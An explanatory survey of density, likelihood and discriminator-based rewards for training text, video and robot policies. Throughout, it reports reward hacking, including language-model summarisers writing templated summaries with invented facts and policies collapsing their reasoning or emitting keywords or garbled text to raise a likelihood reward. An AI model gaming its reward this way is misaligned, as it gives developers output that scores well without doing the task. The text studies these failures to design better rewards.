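Suppose a machine cuts square tiles with sides between 1 and 3 centimetres, and every side length is equally likely. The probability density over side length is then the same for all tiles, but the density over area is three times as high for the smallest tiles as for the largest. A one-millimetre step in side length covers a wider range of areas for a large tile than for a small one, so the same probability is spread more thinly. Measuring by area instead of side length therefore makes the small tiles "more probable" without changing the tiles themselves.

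In general, if a reversible function f turns each description x into a new one, the density becomes

p_new( f(x) ) = p_old(x) / | f′(x) |

With many dimensions, the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much f stretches volume around x, replaces f′(x). Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, some reversible change of description can give every point almost any density. Such a change could make a normal image look improbable and a bizarre one look probable without losing any information about either.

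The typical set has the same weakness, because its definition uses log-density. Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of description can spread the data evenly over a cube, where every point has the same density and passes every typicality test. They also show that a change that preserves the data's overall distribution can still swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one.

A ratio of two densities avoids this problem, because changing how the data is described divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But the developer has to choose the second distribution, and that choice determines what counts as unusual.

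None of this carries over directly to text, because a language model assigns each text a probability rather than a density. Replacing every text with a unique code number would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their proof covers only continuous data, but they note that discrete data has a related problem, because someone has to decide which outputs count as the same.

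Suppose 60% of diners praise the lamb, in 100 equally common wordings, and 5% write "Nice food". Each wording about the lamb has a probability of 0.6%, so "Nice food" is the most probable review even though far more diners praised the lamb. If the developer grouped reviews by meaning, praise for the lamb would be more probable than "Nice food". The averaged reward also depends on tokenisation, the way a system cuts text into tokens. Cutting a text into twice as many tokens halves its average log-probability per token if the total stays the same.

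### Summaries rewarded for fluency

In *The Summary Loop*, Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) used a density reward to train a model to summarise news articles without example summaries. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on news, then rescaled the log-probability it gave each summary to run roughly from 0 to 1 and called this the fluency score.

Fluency alone would favour bland sentences with no connection to the article, so the team added a coverage score. They blanked out 15 keywords in the article and had a second model fill them in, once with the summary and once without it. The coverage score was how much the summary increased the share of blanks filled correctly. The total reward was five times coverage plus fluency. The team kept both scoring models frozen because they worried that models trained at the same time might learn to exploit the reward together.

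The fluency score penalised unusual content even in professional writing. Of two headlines written by journalists, one about Carlos Ghosn's first public appearance since his arrest scored 0.75, while one about the football club Monaco signing a "giant Brazilian" for a "relegation scrap" scored 0.16.

During training, the summariser developed several bad habits, and the team added a penalty of 2 points for each:

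- **Repetition.** The penalty applied if any three-word sequence appeared twice.
- **Unfinished sentences.** The penalty applied if the summary hit the length limit without a marker for the end of the text.
- **Fill-in templates.** One model wrote every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z", often inventing facts to fit. The penalty applied if a word appeared in the same position in more than half of the last 100 summaries.

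In the final models, repetition remained in 2% of summaries, missing endings in 5% and templates in 2.5%. The template scored well on both parts of the reward because it was a fluent sentence and its names helped to fill the blanks. In 2026, Wang, Hou and colleagues reported a similar drift towards templated prose in a newer language model trained on log-probability.

The Summary Loop outperformed earlier systems that learned without example summaries on word overlap with human summaries, the standard measure. It also beat the human summaries on its own reward, scoring 0.627 to their 0.612 for fluency and 0.404 to their 0.392 for coverage. To check what these scores meant, one of the researchers read 200 summaries from this system and two others that had learned from human summaries, without knowing which system wrote each one.

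| System | Fluency score | Ungrammatical summaries | Inaccurate summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-Generator with Coverage | 0.508 | 7% | 11% |
| Bottom-Up | 0.538 | 15% | 31% |
| Summary Loop | 0.627 | 18% | 24% |

The fluency score was meant to measure the quality of writing, but among the three systems, the higher the score, the more often the summaries were ungrammatical. Part of the reason is that the Pointer-Generator copied long passages from the articles, and copied sentences are usually grammatical. The Summary Loop merged and rewrote sentences, which made errors more likely. Laban and colleagues accept that their reward encourages likely sequences of words, which are not necessarily grammatical, and suggest adding a separate grammar score.

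The penalties worked well against the habits they targeted, but someone first had to notice each habit and write a rule for it. No rule covered inaccuracy, and about a quarter of the summaries contradicted the article.

### Robots rewarded for predictable video

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, applied a density reward to movement. Their method, VIPER, trains a model to predict the next frame in videos of experts, then freezes it. A new agent earns a reward at each step for making the next frame probable:

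r = log p(next frame | earlier frames) + β · (exploration bonus)

The team recognised the problem with maximising probability, citing the biased coin and a model of handwritten digits whose most probable image is often an empty background. The bonus is meant to stand in for the entropy term that, as shown earlier, turns maximising into matching. It only approximates that term, because it rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and doesn't measure the entropy of the agent's behaviour. In one version, the bonus is larger where several models make different predictions about what will happen next.

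VIPER trained agents on 28 tasks, including simulated walking, Atari games and robot-arm manipulation, without showing them the tasks' real rewards. The agents came close to expert performance in the movement tasks and approached the performance of agents trained on the real reward in the Atari games. On the robot-arm tasks, where the real reward arrived only after long sequences of correct actions, they did better than agents trained on that reward.

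The expert videos probably helped. For the movement tasks, the team trained agents on the real rewards, recorded 1,000 attempts at each task, and kept the 50 best. These show a narrow range of successful behaviour, so the most probable course of action is likely to be a good one, as with the coin that nearly always lands heads.

The exploits that did appear were much like those in text, with motionless videos in place of repeated sentences. On the robot-arm tasks, the video model gave high likelihood to videos in which nothing moved, and agents trained on it rarely touched anything. Neighbouring frames in the expert videos were nearly identical, partly because the arms started slowly, so an agent that stood still matched the predictions well. The team fixed this by using only every fourth frame, which made the experts' movement easier to see. When they replaced the likelihood with the distance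 between predicted and actual frame encodings, agents again often froze in one pose.

Without the exploration bonus, the agents' behaviour collapsed, and performance improved as the team raised the bonus until it had the same weight as the likelihood. This experiment can't show whether the bonus helped by restoring variety or by getting agents to try more things early in training, which would help with almost any reward.

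Another failure, in the Atari game Pong, came from an error in the measure. The expert never conceded a point, so the opponent's score was zero in every training video. Once a learning agent conceded a point, the scoreboard showed a number that did not appear in those videos, and the agent began to play erratically. Hiding the scoreboard made play more stable.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, criticised VIPER for depending too heavily on its training videos. When they gave its video model new expert videos, with behaviour just as good as in training, the rewards dropped markedly. An agent that found a different but equally good way to do a task would receive a lower reward.

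They replaced log-likelihood with a measure of how confident the model's predictions are. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the next frame from the previous two, and the agent earns more when the possible predictions vary less. In symbols, the reward is

r = Σ p(z | history) · log p(z | history) = −H( p(· | history) )

where z stands for a possible next frame. The idea is that predictions vary little after expert behaviour, which the model knows well, and vary more after unfamiliar behaviour. In practice, the team estimated this quantity from samples, because computing it exactly would take too long.

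In the coin example, a head earns −0.737 bits under log-likelihood and a tail −1.322, so the policy earns more by favouring heads. Under the new reward, every toss earns −0.971 bits, so favouring heads gains nothing. But the policy would still earn more by switching to a more predictable coin, if it could. The reward still favours situations with predictable outcomes, even though it no longer favours the most likely outcome in a given situation. Escontrela and colleagues had noted a similar weakness in VIPER, whose agents may seek out states where the video model is least uncertain.

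Huang and colleagues tested their method on ten robot manipulation tasks, where it beat the best alternative by 38% on a group of seven and by 35% on the other three. These results are weaker evidence about the density reward than VIPER's were, because every method in the comparison also received the real reward for completing the task. The exploration bonus also had a weight of 0.95 on nearly all tasks, against 0.05 for the density reward. On the two tasks where the team varied these weights, performance fell sharply when either one dominated. Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent that explores too little may settle on a mediocre strategy.

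### Aiming for ordinary probability

An entropy bonus of the right size removes the incentive to write the most probable text, but the policy can still be only as good as the model behind the reward. Zhang and colleagues found that plain random samples from GPT-2 were the most varied and the worst-rated of the text they compared. A policy that matched GPT-2's distribution would have written equally poor text. They point out that training a language model ensures that good text gets a reasonable probability, but doesn't ensure that all probable text is good. Sharpening the distribution somewhat therefore improves quality, but the developer has to stop before the likelihood trap, where more probable text is worse.

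Another option is to aim for a target value or range instead of a maximum. For example, a developer could use the reward

r(y) = −| −log p(y) − H |

where H is the expected information content for the prompt. The highest-scoring texts then have ordinary probability, and neither an empty review nor an endlessly repeated one scores well unless its information content happens to match H.

Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler version of this idea for generating text. Their method favoured probable text but discarded anything above the turning point at −58. At the same level of variety, it did worse than every other method they tested. One problem was that they used the same cutoff for every prompt. It removed almost nothing for some prompts, while for others it removed nearly half the samples and kept the worse ones.

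Rewarding a target range of probability would not fix the other problem, which is that two texts can have the same probability and very different quality. When the team compared pairs of texts with equal total likelihood, raters clearly preferred those from a method that mildly favours probable words at each step over random samples. A policy could exploit this problem by mixing extremes. If the target is 3 nats of information per token, a text could alternate between tokens that are almost certain and tokens with a probability of about 1 in 400, and its average would match the target.

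Checking each word separately makes this harder. Locally typical sampling, which Meister and colleagues introduced alongside the coin example, calculates how much information the next word is expected to carry. It then gathers the words closest to that amount until they hold a chosen share of the probability, and picks one of them at random. In a test on story writing, it performed about as well as other methods. Its two settings earned average human ratings of 4.15 and 4.13, compared with 4.09 to 4.13 for the other methods and 4.12 for human stories, with a standard error of 0.02 on each figure. Its text was less repetitive than that of some other methods, but temperature sampling, which only adjusts how strongly the model favours probable words, came equally close to the human level of repetition.

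Even a range applied word by word can fail. For the biased coin, the expected information per toss is 0.971 bits. The information from a head differs from this by 0.23 bits, and that from a tail by 0.35. With a tolerance of 0.3 bits, only heads pass, so the only sequence left is 100 heads. The method works better when there are many possible next words and several are near the average. It is a way to choose words from a finished model, so ratings of the resulting text don't show what a policy would do if it were trained against the same rule.

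Nalisnick and colleagues based a statistical test for images on the typical set. The test compares the average log-likelihood of a batch of images with the average for the training data, and rejects the batch if the two differ too much in either direction. With the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it rejected 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while wrongly rejecting about 1% of batches of real CIFAR-10 images.

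The test fails when two datasets happen to have similar likelihoods. For a PixelCNN trained on clothing, it flagged only 1% of batches of letters, even with 25 images per batch. A Glow model trained on celebrities' faces gave CIFAR-10 pictures almost the same range of likelihoods as faces, so no threshold could have separated them. Nobody had designed these images to pass the test, but rewarding a policy for passing would push it toward this kind of overlap. The policy would also need a score for each image, and the test is much weaker on small batches than on large ones.

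Choi and colleagues proposed training several models on the same data and penalising disagreement between them:

score(x) = average of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

In their experiments with five models, this method separated pictures of house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures better than a test based on distance from the Gaussian's shell. They were puzzled by this, because in a simple Gaussian example the score was still highest at the centre, where samples almost never fall. Nalisnick and colleagues later reported that they could not reproduce the method's performance.

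Adding such a penalty to a reward could discourage a policy from exploiting one model's mistakes if the other models don't share them. It would not correct the objective, because five accurate models of the biased coin would all assign the highest probability to 100 heads. The penalty would be zero, and the policy would still produce that sequence.

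## Rewards for making a reference answer probable

A language model's probabilities can also serve as a reward without pushing the policy towards predictable text. In one family of methods, the policy writes out its reasoning before answering a question, and the reward is how probable a known reference answer becomes after that reasoning. This resembles a density reward, but it scores a different text. Write x for the question, z for the reasoning, y for the policy's own answer and y* for the reference answer:

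density reward: log p(y | x)

reference-answer reward: log π(y* | x, z)

A reference-answer reward scores text from the dataset, which the policy can't make shorter or duller. Under a density reward, the policy writes the text that gets scored, so it can make that text bland or repetitive. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that a bonus of this kind more than tripled the average response length, made responses repetitive and roughly halved their quality score.

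To compute the reward, the developer replaces the policy's answer with the reference answer and runs the model once on the resulting text to get the probability of each reference token. No program or judge has to decide whether the policy's answer was correct, but the developer must choose how to combine the token probabilities into one number.

### From token probabilities to a reward

The simplest choice is to multiply them, which gives the probability of the whole reference answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call this method VeriFree. They show that it has the same average as a reward for exact matches. If the policy samples an answer y and gets 1 when y = y* and 0 otherwise, its expected reward after reasoning z is

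Σ π(y | x, z) · 1[y = y*] = π(y* | x, z)

If the reference answer has a probability of 0.3, the exact-match reward is 1 about three times in ten, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time, which removes some randomness from training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with VeriFree scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 65.9% when a separate model checked answers during training.

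Zhou and colleagues trained only on reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. Multiplying token probabilities becomes a problem with longer answers, because a single unexpected word can make the score very low. Suppose a question asks how insulation helps a household, and the reference answer is "reduces energy expenditure". After sound reasoning, the policy gives "reduces" and "energy" a probability of 0.9 each, but its most likely last word is "use", and it gives "expenditure" only 0.01. The table treats each word as one token.

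| Way of combining | Reference ends in "use" (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | Reference ends in "expenditure" (0.9, 0.9, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Product (VeriFree) | 0.73 | 0.008 |
| Logarithm of the product | −0.32 | −4.82 |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 1.1 | 5.0 |

In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) chose the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities because a synonym lowers it only slightly. When they replaced it with the likelihood of the whole answer, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

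The arithmetic mean tolerates errors as well as synonyms. If the policy had reasoned badly and expected "reduces energy production", it might also have given "expenditure" a probability of 0.01, and the score would still be 0.60.

RLPR also subtracts a baseline, which is the mean token probability when the policy gets no chance to reason:

reward = clip( mean with reasoning − mean without reasoning, 0, 1 )

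If the policy would have given the insulation answer a mean probability of 0.50 without reasoning, the reward is 0.10. Many training algorithms compare several attempts at the same question, and subtracting the same number from every attempt's reward doesn't change the comparison. Clipping still matters because it gives zero reward to every attempt whose reasoning made the reference answer less probable. Without the baseline step, accuracy on TheoremQA was 52.7%.

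To check the reward, Yu and colleagues had people mark responses to 100 prompts as correct or incorrect. On general questions, the mean probability ranked a correct response above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, according to the survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), *Checking the Checkers*. A rule-based checker did so 61% of the time and a trained verifier 69%. The responses came from an existing model, so the test doesn't show how accurate the ranking remains once a policy trains against it.

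*NOVER* (2025) ranks attempts by the perplexity of the reference answer after each one. The policy makes eight attempts at each question, and the one with the lowest perplexity gets a reward of 1. The others get 0 if the question has a clear answer, or 7/8, 6/8 and so on if it is open-ended. Ranking keeps one extreme value from dominating an update, but it also discards information about absolute quality, since the best of eight poor attempts still gets 1.

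Before ranking, NOVER corrects for a length bias by dividing the average negative log-probability by 1 + log(length), where length is that of the reasoning. This creates an incentive to pad the reasoning. With the probabilities from the right-hand column of the table, the adjusted perplexity falls from about 1.33 with 100 tokens of reasoning to about 1.22 with 1,000, although the reference answer is no more probable. A separate efficiency reward counteracts this incentive by favouring attempts that are both shorter and lower in perplexity than others.

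### Comparing the designs on the same tasks

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models with several of these rewards. The table gives results for the Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers. Greedy success is the share of problems solved when the model always picks the most likely token, and sampled success is the share solved when it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Perplexity is measured on the reference answer.

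| Training | Greedy success | Sampled success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |
| Reward of 1 for a correct answer | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Mean token probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |

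The success rate with greedy decoding hardly depended on the choice of reward. Across both models and a second set of mathematics problems, the best and worst rewards never differed by more than four points. But rewarding log-probability gave the best perplexity and the lowest success rate when answers were sampled.

The two results have a common explanation. Suppose the policy has narrowed a problem down to two answers, with a 60% chance that the first is right. It can commit to the first answer, giving it probability 0.98 and the second 0.02, or hedge, giving them 0.6 and 0.4.

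| | Greedy success | Sampled success | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 60% | about 60% | −1.58 |
| Hedge | 60% | 52% | −0.67 |

A probability reward encourages a model to commit to one answer, because the average reward equals the model's success rate when its answers are sampled. A log-probability reward heavily penalises confident mistakes, so it encourages hedging. Kwiatkowski and colleagues likewise suggest that models trained on log-probability spread some probability over all plausible answers. A developer who plans to use greedy answers loses little from this and gets probabilities that better reflect the model's uncertainty.

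Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, also found little difference on mathematics and science, where models trained on the same data with a log-probability reward and with a binary reward both averaged 31.5%. On general-knowledge benchmarks, the log-probability model scored slightly higher, 36.4% to 34.6%.

### Long answers and vanishing reasoning

The designs differed much more on long answers that no program can check. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used mathematical proofs and replies to everyday instructions and measured how well each trained model predicted new reference answers.

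The models learned almost nothing from the probability reward on proofs. The Llama model initially gave reference tokens a typical probability of about 0.28. A 200-token proof would then have a probability of around 10⁻¹¹², so good and bad reasoning would both get almost no reward. Log-probability avoids this because it adds up the tokens' log-probabilities, so each improvement counts however small the product of the probabilities is. Using it as the reward reduced perplexity from 3.62 to 3.04.

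However, supervised fine-tuning without any reasoning also reached 3.04. The policy trained on log-probability had nearly stopped reasoning, going from an average of 474 reasoning tokens to about 9, including formatting. Training on mean token probability had the same effect. On short mathematics problems, training on log-probability also shortened the reasoning at first, but its length then recovered.

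Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the initial drop in reasoning length to the starting models, which gave reference answers higher log-probability after shorter reasoning, so training favoured short reasoning before the policy had learned to reason usefully. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning kept the reasoning long but made performance worse. Fine-tuning the model beforehand to write reference answers after its own reasoning also kept the length stable, but the result only matched ordinary fine-tuning. The team has no complete explanation, but notes that Tang and colleagues (2025) eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers with a related reward, after about ten times as much training.

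In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse when they trained on general questions and answers with RLPR's arithmetic mean. The reasoning became short and repetitive, and a language-model judge rated it poorly. They blame the many easy tokens in a long answer. Suppose 95 of 100 reference tokens are easy, and good reasoning raises the probability of each of the other five from 0.1 to 0.5. The arithmetic mean rises by only 0.02, and trivial reasoning could raise it as much by making each easy token about two percentage points more probable.

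Two remedies kept the reasoning long. One was to use the geometric mean, and the other was to give more weight to tokens that the model finds hard to predict without reasoning. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score over nine benchmarks was 50.8 for the arithmetic mean, 54.9 for the geometric mean and 56.2 for the better weighting scheme.

But the choice of average can't be the whole explanation. Reasoning also collapsed under one of Kwiatkowski and colleagues' rewards, the average log-probability, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean. The two teams used different models and data, and Wang, Liu and colleagues also gave no credit to reasoning that did worse than no reasoning, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

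It is also debatable whether lost reasoning is reward hacking. The policies trained on proofs predicted reference proofs better than before, and nobody graded the proofs they wrote. In the nine-benchmark comparison, the 8-billion-parameter model with collapsed reasoning still beat supervised fine-tuning, which scored 46.0, while a 3-billion-parameter one fell slightly below it. A developer who wanted a model that explains its answers would consider the collapse a failure in either case.

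### What a policy can exploit

The policy can't copy the reference answer because it doesn't see it while reasoning, but it can learn what the dataset's answers tend to look like and write text that makes their vocabulary more probable. The clearest evidence that policies do this comes from *NOVER*. In one version of the experiment, some policies stopped reasoning and wrote little more than a keyword, such as the name of the academic discipline. In other runs, the reasoning grew into long, garbled text. *NOVER* describes both as reward hacking, though it tracked output length and did not measure how much a keyword alone raised the reward.

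*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) describes a related system in which one model rewrites questions to help another solve them. The rewriter loses reward if its version lowers the perplexity of the correct answer too much, since this suggests that it has revealed the answer. The same test wouldn't work for a policy's reasoning, because the policy is trained to lower that perplexity.

The policy often supplies the probabilities for its own reward, so it can score higher by making the reference answer probable after any reasoning, including bad reasoning. Both VeriFree and the log-probability method train the policy directly on the reference answer as well as on the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that ends with 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. Log-probability training pushes the policy at full strength to answer 6 anyway, while VeriFree scales the push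 by the probability of 6, which is low after such reasoning. Their hypothesis, still unconfirmed, is that the stronger push could teach policies to give answers that don't follow from their reasoning. The similar greedy success rates in the later comparison show no obvious harm to accuracy, but they don't measure whether the reasoning supported the answers.

The failures the NOVER team observed came from the opposite arrangement, in which the scoring model stayed fixed while the policy changed. The team attributes both the keywords and the garbled text to the growing mismatch between the two. Moving the scoring model a tenth of the way towards the policy every 100 steps greatly reduced the problem, although some runs still ended in garbled text. Training stayed stable for more than 200,000 steps when the team added the efficiency reward and gave no credit for badly formatted outputs.

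An independent reference answer limits how far a self-scoring policy can drift. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) describes the risk of taking targets from the model's own attempts instead. If many attempts agree on the same wrong answer, training rewards reasoning that supports it. With a human-written reference, this can happen only if the reference is wrong.

Even a correct reference answer is usually only one of many good phrasings. In the same paper, after an unhelpful web search, "May 25, 1965" had an average log-probability of −3.38 per token and "25 May 1965" had −5.78, so the typical token in the first format was about 11 times as probable. Reasoning can therefore earn more reward by steering the model towards the reference's format without bringing it closer to the right date, which is an error of the objective.

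How much the reference's wording matters probably depends on the length of the answers. Zhou and colleagues collected several correct forms of each answer to a set of mathematics problems and trained a small model on all of them. It did only slightly better than a model trained on a single form of each answer. Explanations and essays can vary far more, and no comparable test exists for them. Using embeddings to compare the meaning of the policy's own answer with that of the reference would make the wording matter less, but it would also let the policy choose the text that gets scored.

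## Discriminator rewards in adversarial imitation

A density reward ignores how often the policy produces an output, so a policy that writes the same review a thousand times gets the same reward for every copy. A discriminator that trains alongside the policy can lower the reward for outputs the policy overuses. Researchers developed discriminator rewards largely for robots and simulated characters, whose policies act over many steps and receive a reward at each one. This creates ways to exploit the reward that don't exist when a text receives a single score.

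### Generative adversarial imitation learning

The simplest way to copy an expert is behavioural cloning, which is supervised fine-tuning applied to actions. As with text, the policy gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) instead compared whole patterns of behaviour using the occupancy measure, ρ(s, a). This is how often a policy encounters situation s and takes action a, with later steps counting for less. Each policy has a unique occupancy measure, so a policy that matches the expert's measure has copied the expert.

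Their method, usually shortened to GAIL, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its situations and actions.
2. Update the discriminator D to tell these pairs from the expert's. D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert.
3. Convert D into a reward for each recorded step. GAIL uses −log(1 − D).
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, keeping the change small so that noise in the estimates does little damage.

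Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, after training an expert for each on the task's real reward. On most of the harder movement tasks, GAIL reached at least 70% of expert performance with every number of demonstrations they tried. On the hardest, a humanoid, it matched the expert every time, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, moving a simple arm to a target. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as the experts had.

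### What an ideal discriminator measures

Suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of examples from the expert and the policy. For any one pair, training pushes D towards the value that maximises

ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D)

where ρ_E and ρ_π are the pair's frequencies under the expert and the policy. The maximum is where ρ_E / D = ρ_π / (1 − D), which gives

D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

The logit of D, which is the number a classifier computes before turning it into a probability, is then

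ℓ = log( D* / (1 − D*) ) = log( ρ_E / ρ_π )

The logit is the logarithm of the density ratio. Once the policy matches the expert, the ratio is 1 for every pair, so D is 1/2 and the logit is zero.

The four restaurant reviews show how this protects variety. If the policy always writes A, which diners write 40% of the time, then D*(A) is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, and the logit is −0.92. The policy never writes B, C or D, so their D* is 1 and their logit is infinite. The policy therefore gets a large reward the first time it writes one of them. As it writes B more often, B's logit falls, reaching zero when the policy writes B as often as diners do.

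The logit, averaged over the policy's own outputs, equals −KL(π ‖ p), where π is the policy and p is the diners' distribution. This is the same objective as a density reward with an entropy bonus of weight 1. A discriminator that stays accurate as the policy changes therefore supplies the entropy term automatically.

### Rewards for surviving and quitting

A policy that acts over many steps can often influence how many rewards it collects. For example, a robot can finish its task quickly, delay finishing, or fall over and end the attempt. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so each extra step adds to the total reward, while the alternative, log D, is always negative, so each extra step reduces it.

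Suppose an expert finishes a task in 10 steps. The table compares a policy that copies the expert so well that D is 0.5 at every step, one that stalls for 100 steps at D = 0.2, and one that ends the attempt after one step at D = 0.2. The best total in each row is in bold.

| Reward per step | Copies the expert | Loiters | Quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 6.9 | **22.3** | 0.2 |
| log D | −6.9 | −160.9 | **−1.6** |
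| log D − log(1 − D) | **0** | −138.6 | −1.4 |

The reward in the bottom row, used by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL, 2017), is the logit itself. The perfect copy scores highest under this reward, but a beginner may still score higher by quitting than by continuing. Ten steps at D = 0.4 total −4.1, so quitting is better until the policy can keep D above about 0.47. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that agents commonly learn to end episodes early under this reward, because the discriminator can easily identify an untrained policy.

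Retraining the discriminator can teach it that experts don't loiter, but the resulting reward can still favor loitering. In a small example from Kostrikov and colleagues, an expert moves from place 1 to place 2 and then to the goal. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. An ideal discriminator trained on this learner gives D = 0 to the backward step, 1/2 to each step from 1 to 2, and 2/3 to the step to the goal. With GAIL's reward and a standard discount of 1% per step, the total reward is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour. The detour scores higher because the learner is rewarded twice for the step from 1 to 2 and gets zero reward, rather than a penalty, for going back.

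This error comes from the objective, since the discriminator here is ideal and up to date. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues point out in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that the theory linking these rewards to matching the expert assumes all episodes have the same length. Training a language model with one score for each whole response meets that assumption, but training it with a reward for every token may not.

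The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper with a discriminator that always output 0.5, which gave the robot a reward of 0.69 for every step without falling. The discriminator used no demonstrations, but the robot still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning.

### Scoring the end of an episode

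Programmers usually treat the end of an episode as a state where the agent stays forever and earns zero reward. Ending the episode is then worse than continuing if every ordinary step earns a positive reward, and better if every ordinary step earns a negative one. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), a method by Kostrikov and colleagues, uses the discriminator to score the end state too. It adds a number to each state's description, set to 1 in the end state and 0 elsewhere, and includes end states in both the expert's data and the policy's.

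In the example above, suppose D is also 0.5 in the end state. Over 100 steps, the policy that copies the expert now earns 69 under GAIL's reward, from 10 steps of doing the task and 90 steps in the end state. The policy that loiters still earns 22. If the expert's skill is to stay upright, the fix instead discourages ending the episode. The expert's data contain few end states, so D is low there and the policy can no longer escape negative rewards by falling over.

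To provide demonstrations for testing the fix, people wearing virtual-reality headsets guided a simulated robot arm to touch a block quickly or push one block next to another. Given 600 of these demonstrations, an agent with GAIL's reward and no score for the end state failed completely, while DAC learned quickly. DAC also needed about a tenth as much practice as earlier methods on average, but this was because it reused old experience, not because it scored the end state.

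Orsini and colleagues confirmed the bias on a much larger scale. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten combinations of task and demonstrations, varying more than 50 design choices. In five of the ten, better behaviour tends to lengthen episodes. On these five, GAIL's positive reward did much better than the others when the end state had no score. Adding the score removed this advantage, which suggests that much of it came from agents being rewarded for surviving.

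Some tasks have several possible end states, only one of which is good. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that existing rewards fail in such tasks and proposes a different reward formula. The new formula did better than earlier versions of GAIL on tasks with one or several end states.

### Searching for a better formula

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for a conversion automatically. They gave a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, four known formulas and had it combine and alter them. They used each new formula to train a policy on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, and kept the formulas whose policies behaved most like the expert. After 200 candidates, the best was

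r = 0.5 · sigmoid(ℓ) · ( tanh(ℓ) + 1 )

The sigmoid function turns the logit back into D, so the formula simplifies to

r = D³ / ( D² + (1 − D)² )

This reward rises from 0 to 1 and stays very low until the policy's behaviour is fairly convincing. It is 0.25 at D = 0.5 and about 0.012 at D = 0.2. In the worked example, copying the expert gets a total reward of 2.5 and loitering for 100 steps gets 1.2, so copying now scores higher, as it should. Because the reward is still never negative, loitering can eventually overtake copying, but this takes 213 steps instead of the 32 it takes under GAIL's reward.

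On Space Invaders, the new formula reduced the distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's by 20% compared with GAIL, and raised the score by 12.5%. It also beat the older formulas on two other games and had the best average on a set of simulated robots. Chirra and colleagues attribute these results to how it rewards poor behaviour. Nearly random play typically had a logit of −2, for which GAIL's reward is 0.13 per step and the new formula's is 0.002.

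The robots' episodes all lasted 1,000 steps, so a weaker survival bias can't explain the new formula's advantage there. It may explain part of the advantage in the games, where episodes varied in length. Chirra and colleagues suspect that AIRL did badly on the games because its mostly negative rewards encouraged agents to end them early. They also acknowledge that the new formula isn't theoretically guaranteed to lead to the expert's behaviour.

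### When the discriminator is too good

A discriminator can separate the expert from the policy so completely that its score stops being useful. Suppose an expert's strides are between 60 and 70 centimetres long, and a beginner's are between 20 and 30. An ideal discriminator gives D = 0 to everything the beginner does, so a 30-centimetre stride gets the same reward as a 20-centimetre one, even though it is closer to the expert's. If every action earns the same reward c, the average reward is c for any policy, and training has no direction in which to improve. If the reward is log D, it is negative infinity when D = 0, and the values a computer produces near that limit are arbitrary.

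A better classifier makes this problem worse, so the problem is another error in the objective. The density ratio is zero for every stride the beginner takes, whether it is 5 or 50 centimetres shorter than the expert's. A beginner can learn from a real discriminator only because the discriminator is imperfect and tends to give slightly higher scores to strides that are slightly closer to the expert's.

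Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) showed in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* how easily a discriminator can learn to separate a policy's movements perfectly from the reference data. They used Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a 2021 method that rewards a simulated character when a discriminator takes its movements for recorded human ones. They trained a walking policy on half a million, 2 million or 5 million samples, then paused its training and retrained the discriminator. Within 75 training steps, the discriminator reached 100% accuracy and its scores for the policy's movements dropped to zero.

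In another experiment, Diwan and colleagues paused the policy's training but kept training the discriminator. The rewards for the unchanged policy varied widely, though less so when the policy had trained for longer. Training on such a changing reward can make a policy worse. They show a walking policy that degraded partway through training before it eventually learned the task.

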